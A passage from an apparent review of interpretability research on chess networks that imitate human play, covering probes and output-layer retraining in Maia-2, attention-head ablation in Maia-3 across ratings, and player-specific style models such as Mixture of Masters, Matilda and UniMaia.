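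On 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, a 23M-parameter version of Maia-3 predicted the human move 56.6% of the time, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2, which is about the same size. The different treatment of ratings may not explain the gain, since Maia-3 also has a different architecture and takes earlier positions as input.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Suppose Black attacks White's knight on e5 twice and White defends it once. Maia-2 leaves the knight there and loses it when set to a rating of 1100, but retreats it when set to 2000. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues test two explanations for this kind of difference. The network may represent the danger to the knight less clearly at low ratings, or it may represent the danger equally well at both ratings, but that representation may affect its move less at 1100.

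To find suitable positions, the researchers ran Maia-2 at all 11 rating categories on positions from Lichess games, always giving both players the same rating. They kept positions where the network's first choice changes from a weaker move to Stockfish's best move as the rating rises, and never changes back. They also required the move at the lowest rating to be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points. This left 1,147,280 positions. The selection guarantees that Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at the highest, so its accuracy on this set doesn't measure how often it blunders in ordinary games.

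The researchers then trained linear probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts. Of these, 128 concern a threat on a particular square, such as whether the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. The other 44 include pins, forks, open files and the safety of the king and queen. In 93.6% of the positions, the high-rating move deals with at least one concept that the low-rating move does not.

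The probes were right 96.0% of the time after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a given concept, accuracy hardly varied between ratings, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one rating also worked at others. Those trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the format of the representation changes only slightly with rating. Jiao and colleagues conclude that a loss of the measured knowledge does not explain the blunders.

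### Whether the concepts could have become harder to decode

This is a weak test of the first explanation, because the network's design makes these concepts unlikely to become much harder to decode at low ratings. All 172 can be computed from the current board, which Maia-2 receives as input. Its encoder never receives the rating, and the residual stream carries the encoder's output past both blocks. To make a threat harder to decode, the blocks would have to cancel or overwhelm information already in the stream. This is possible, since probes detect material and threats less accurately in AlphaZero's later layers than in its early ones. But two blocks provide little opportunity for it, and predicting weaker moves doesn't require it.

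The high accuracy is also hard to interpret. Jiao and colleagues report no probes on the raw board or on an untrained network, two controls that McGrath's group used. They used equal numbers of positions with and without each concept, but do not describe matching the positions in any other way. Suppose the opponent has a piece on e5 in a fifth of the positions without the e5 threat. A probe that only detects an enemy piece on e5 would be right in every position with the threat and in 80% of the others. Its overall accuracy would be 90%, even though it used no information about attackers and defenders.

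Knowledge that depends on future moves would be a stronger test, because the input does not contain it. Researchers could train a probe to predict the third move of a combination, as Jenner's group did for Leela, and check whether its accuracy is lower at lower ratings. Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move planning to future work.

### Retraining the output layer

Stable probe accuracy doesn't show that the network could use the information to play better. To test whether it could, the researchers froze everything except the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, and trained a separate copy of that layer for each concept. They used only positions where the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the network's move at the lowest rating was a blunder that ignored it. There were enough such positions for 71 concepts. Each copy learned to choose the best move at all 11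 ratings.

They also tried steering with a sparse autoencoder. For each concept, they amplified between one and 20 related features by a factor of two to 20, and left the original output layer in place. As a control, they amplified random features instead. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in positions not used for training.

| Rating | Original | Random steering | Concept steering | Retrained output layer |
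|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining a linear layer on the network's frozen state removes most of the difference between ratings. Jiao and colleagues argue that such a layer can only reweight what the state contains, so the information needed for the better moves must have been available at low ratings. They are right, but the state also encodes much of the board position, and the new layer could have learned a good deal about how to respond to it.

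The way the researchers selected positions makes this learning easier. One concept, for example, is that an enemy piece on e5 has too few defenders, and a move can deal with it by capturing the piece. The new layer for this concept therefore trains on positions where the answer is usually a capture on e5, and it can improve greatly just by raising the scores of those captures. It then only has to choose which piece captures. At least 27 of the 71 retrained layers concern a threat on one particular square, since only 44 of the original concepts are of other kinds.

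To test whether each layer had simply learned to play better in general, Jiao and colleagues applied it to positions selected for other concepts. On average, the layers did worse on these positions than the original network in every rating band except the lowest. They take this as evidence that the improvement is specific to the concept. We would also expect this result from a layer that has learned to favour captures on e5, even in positions where they are bad.

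In another test, the new layers were trained only at the highest rating. They still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so they had not simply adapted to the low-rating states. But Maia-2 already plays the best move in all these positions at the highest rating. Training there mainly makes the network more confident in moves it would have chosen anyway, and a general preference for moves that address the concept would have the same effect. A useful control would train the same kind of layer on the encoder's output, before the rating has any effect. If that layer did nearly as well, most of the 82.8% would come from retraining rather than from decisions that the transformer blocks had already computed but that the network had not used.

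Steering gives a smaller improvement but better evidence about the original network, because it leaves the output layer unchanged. Amplifying features related to a concept nearly triples accuracy in the lowest band, while amplifying random features adds only 1.9 points. The features therefore influence the choice of move, and at low ratings a stronger signal is often enough to change it. Here too, a feature for a poorly defended piece on e5 might just favour captures on e5. Steering changed the average accuracy of the concept probes by only 0.86 percentage points.

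Jiao and colleagues caution that repairing the output layer does not show where the rating has its effect. The original output layer is the same at every rating, so when the move changes, the layer's input must already have changed. The cause must therefore lie in the two transformer blocks, and the retrained layer compensates for it. To find the cause, researchers could run the same position at 1100 and 2000, copy one head's attention weights from the 2000 run into the 1100 run, and see whether the best move returns.

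### Removing each attention head of Maia-3

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies the 23M-parameter version of Maia-3, which has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each. Litman collected 500 forks by each of four pieces (pawn, bishop, knight and rook) from Lichess games. Each fork is a single move that attacks the enemy king and queen at once without capturing anything. Litman then removed each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the forking move's score before the softmax changed.

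To summarise the results at each rating, Litman calculated a centre of mass:

centre = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

where the sums run over all heads, and "effect" is the average size of the change in the score. Suppose only three heads matter at a low rating. Removing the one in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6, and removing those in layers 5 and 7 changes it by 0.1 each. The centre is (1.2 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 0.8 = 3.0. If the effects of the two later heads grow to 0.6 at a high rating, the centre moves to 8.4 / 1.8 = 4.7, even though the head in layer 2 matters as much as before.

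The centre moved deeper for all four pieces, and its average rose at each of the 18 steps in rating. The table compares the total shift for forks with the shifts for two other moves in the same positions. One is the non-fork move to which Maia-3 gives the highest probability, and the other is its most likely blunder that leaves a piece to be captured for free. Litman chose both at a rating of 1500 and used the same moves at every rating.

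| Forking piece | Fork | Most likely other move | Most likely blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 ± 0.04 | +0.22 ± 0.04 | +0.21 ± 0.03 |
| Bishop | +0.55 ± 0.04 | +0.23 ± 0.04 | +0.25 ± 0.03 |
| Knight | +0.88 ± 0.03 | +0.29 ± 0.04 | +0.32 ± 0.03 |
| Rook | +0.52 ± 0.04 | +0.26 ± 0.05 | +0.22 ± 0.03 |

Shifts are measured in layers, and the error bars are 95% confidence intervals. The fork column includes only positions where the fork is Maia-3's first choice at every rating, which leaves between 238 and 368 positions per piece.

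The narrow intervals reflect only the variation between positions in one trained network. Litman reports that initial results from the 5M and 79M versions point the same way. The 18 consecutive rises are weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because Maia-3's rating input moves along a straight line, so a smooth response is unsurprising. Nearly two thirds of the shift for knight forks occurs between ratings of 700 and 1200. For pawn forks, the last step, from 2400 to 2500, is +0.002 ± 0.003, which is compatible with no change.

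Between a third and a half of the shift for forks also occurs for other moves. Greater confidence in a move can't explain why its centre moves deeper, because the centres for the other moves and the blunders also move deeper as the rating rises, even though those moves become less likely. Some of this general shift may not affect play. The policy depends only on the differences between moves' scores, so a head that raises every score equally would show up in Litman's measurements without changing the policy.

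The logit lens provides some independent support. Litman used it to measure where in the network the fork's score first passes 75% of its final value, and this point also comes later as the rating rises.

### Which heads gain influence

Early heads keep their effect through this shift. At every rating, removing head 8 in layer 2 (L2H8) changes the score of a fork by 0.5 to 0.75. For knight forks, two deeper heads, L5H2 and L7H12, become four to eight times as influential between ratings of 700 and 2500, and together account for 30% of the total effect at 2500. L5H2 seems to connect valuable pieces to squares from which a knight could fork them, while L2H8 attends to valuable pieces near each other on a diagonal. Litman suggests that the early head does a basic calculation at all ratings, and that the later heads add more specialised ones at high ratings. These descriptions of the heads are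 hypotheses based on their attention patterns.

Litman also edited the positions to separate the parts of a fork. In one version the knight gives check without attacking the queen, and in the other it attacks the queen without giving check. The centre of mass shifted by 0.40 layers in the first version and 0.34 in the second, compared with 0.86 for the full fork. The fork's shift is larger than the other two combined, which Litman takes as consistent with the network treating a fork as more than a check plus an attack on the queen. But a centre of mass is an average, so there is no reason to expect the shifts to add up even if the network processes the two attacks separately.

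A shift to deeper layers does not necessarily mean longer look-ahead. Litman notes that the direction of the shift matches research on people, who plan further ahead as they gain expertise, but in tests on Lichess puzzles there was no sign that longer solutions rely more on the deeper layers. After subtracting the shift for the most likely other move, the centre moved by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. For sacrifices, the extra shift was indistinguishable from zero.

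### Whether the two studies conflict

In Maia-2, probe accuracy hardly changes with the rating, while in Maia-3, the influence of many heads changes considerably. These findings are compatible because the same information can have more or less influence on a move. A network could represent the enemy king and queen equally well at all ratings but, at higher ratings, make more use of heads that calculate how a knight could attack both. That would fit the second explanation in *Playing Dumb*.

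The Maia-3 results are also consistent with the first explanation. Jiao's fork concepts describe a fork already on the board, whereas Litman studied moves that create one. To find such a move, Maia-3 has to compute that a knight on f4, for example, would attack both pieces, and it may do this less completely at a rating of 700. Some knowledge could therefore remain stable while other knowledge becomes clearer as deeper heads gain influence.

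The networks also differ too much for one study to confirm the other. Maia-2 has two transformer blocks whose tokens describe the whole board, while this version of Maia-3 has eight blocks and a token for each square. The studies also use different positions. Jiao's group chose positions where a low rating leads to a blunder, whereas Litman's main results come from forks that Maia-3 plays at every rating. Litman's study therefore doesn't explain why Maia-3 misses forks at low ratings. To connect the two studies, researchers could take positions where Maia-3 finds a fork only at high ratings and train probes after each layer to detect whether a fork is available on the next move. If the probes' accuracy rose with the rating after layers 5 and 7, and removing heads L5H2 and L7H12 reversed the rise, those heads would be supplying knowledge that the network lacks at low ratings.

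### Separate networks for individual grandmasters

Two players with the same rating can still choose different moves, and one way to model this is to train a network for each player. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, made ten copies of Karvonen's larger Chess-GPT model and trained each on the games of a different grandmaster, computing the loss only on that player's moves.

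Differences in style at this level are small. On games not used in training, each network predicted its own player's moves 48.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.3% for the original model. On the same games, the networks trained on other grandmasters averaged 46.6%. Most of the gain is therefore specific to the player rather than a result of training on stronger games.

To find where the networks differ, the researchers gave two of them the same position and measured the distance between their activations. The distance was larger for positions from games by either network's player than for positions from other players' games, most clearly in layers 10 to 14 of 16. Each network also gave its own player's moves a higher probability than other players' moves. This gap was largest in the opening and smaller later. Frisoni and colleagues argue that the later gap rules out memorised openings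 as the explanation. But the network has also trained more on the middlegames that its player's favourite openings lead to. Comparing different players' moves in the same positions would separate style from familiarity.

The researchers then combined five of the networks into one model. At many points in its computation, a small router assigns weights to the five versions and uses the two with the highest weights. Although the router never receives the player's name, the top two versions held at least 60% of the weight in 84.0% of cases. The figure was at most 0.6% in three control models built from networks trained on random subsets of the same games. The networks for individual players therefore differ in ways the router can use. These differences might not be stylistic, however, because the router could be responding to the openings and types of position that each network handles best.

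### A style vector and a text prompt

A network can also represent individual players as small corrections to a common policy. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) keeps Maia-3 frozen and trains a small second network to adjust the scores of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, using Stockfish's evaluations where available. Each player has a vector of 32 numbers that changes these adjustments. Maia-3 already accounts for the player's rating, so the vector should mostly encode whatever else distinguishes the player.

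Carlson tested this by using a linear probe to predict players' ratings from their vectors. The probe explained only 12% of the variation in ratings among club players and 16% among players rated 2500 or higher. Strength and style are therefore largely separate in this model, though a linear probe could miss a nonlinear relationship. "Style" here means anything that helps predict a player's moves, including a preference for certain openings.

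The vectors improve predictions only slightly, reducing the prediction loss by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250 and by 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Carlson suggests that more moves seem reasonable to weaker players, which leaves more room for individual habits. Above 2900, the gain rises again to 1.1% to 1.5%. Part of this gain probably comes from the vectors compensating for Maia-3's rating input, which becomes an unreliable measure of skill at that level.

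Text can also control the policy. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, keep Leela's BT4 network frozen and add a second branch that receives a prompt describing the players' ratings, the opening or the time control. After each layer, the branch adds a correction r to BT4's activations h, so the next layer B computes

hₙ = Bₙ(hₙ₋₁ + rₙ₋₁)

The corrections start at zero, so the combined network plays exactly like BT4 before training. In a test of following instructions, the trained network matched the human move in 55.9% of positions, compared with 39.2% for BT4 alone.

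When Siu and Istead varied the rating in the prompt, the move probabilities changed fairly smoothly, even though the rating was given as text rather than as a point on a line, as in Maia-3. At ratings far below those in the training data, the policy partly returned to stronger play, probably because the corrections no longer fully outweighed BT4's own preferences. Small changes in phrasing could also alter the moves noticeably, so the network does not fully separate a prompt's meaning from its wording.

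UniMaia shows that BT4, a network trained for strong play, can produce many weaker, more human policies when a branch is added to it, without any change to its own weights. BT4 may not have contained those policies already, because the branch has its own attention and feed-forward steps at every layer and could itself have learned much of what it needs to predict human moves.
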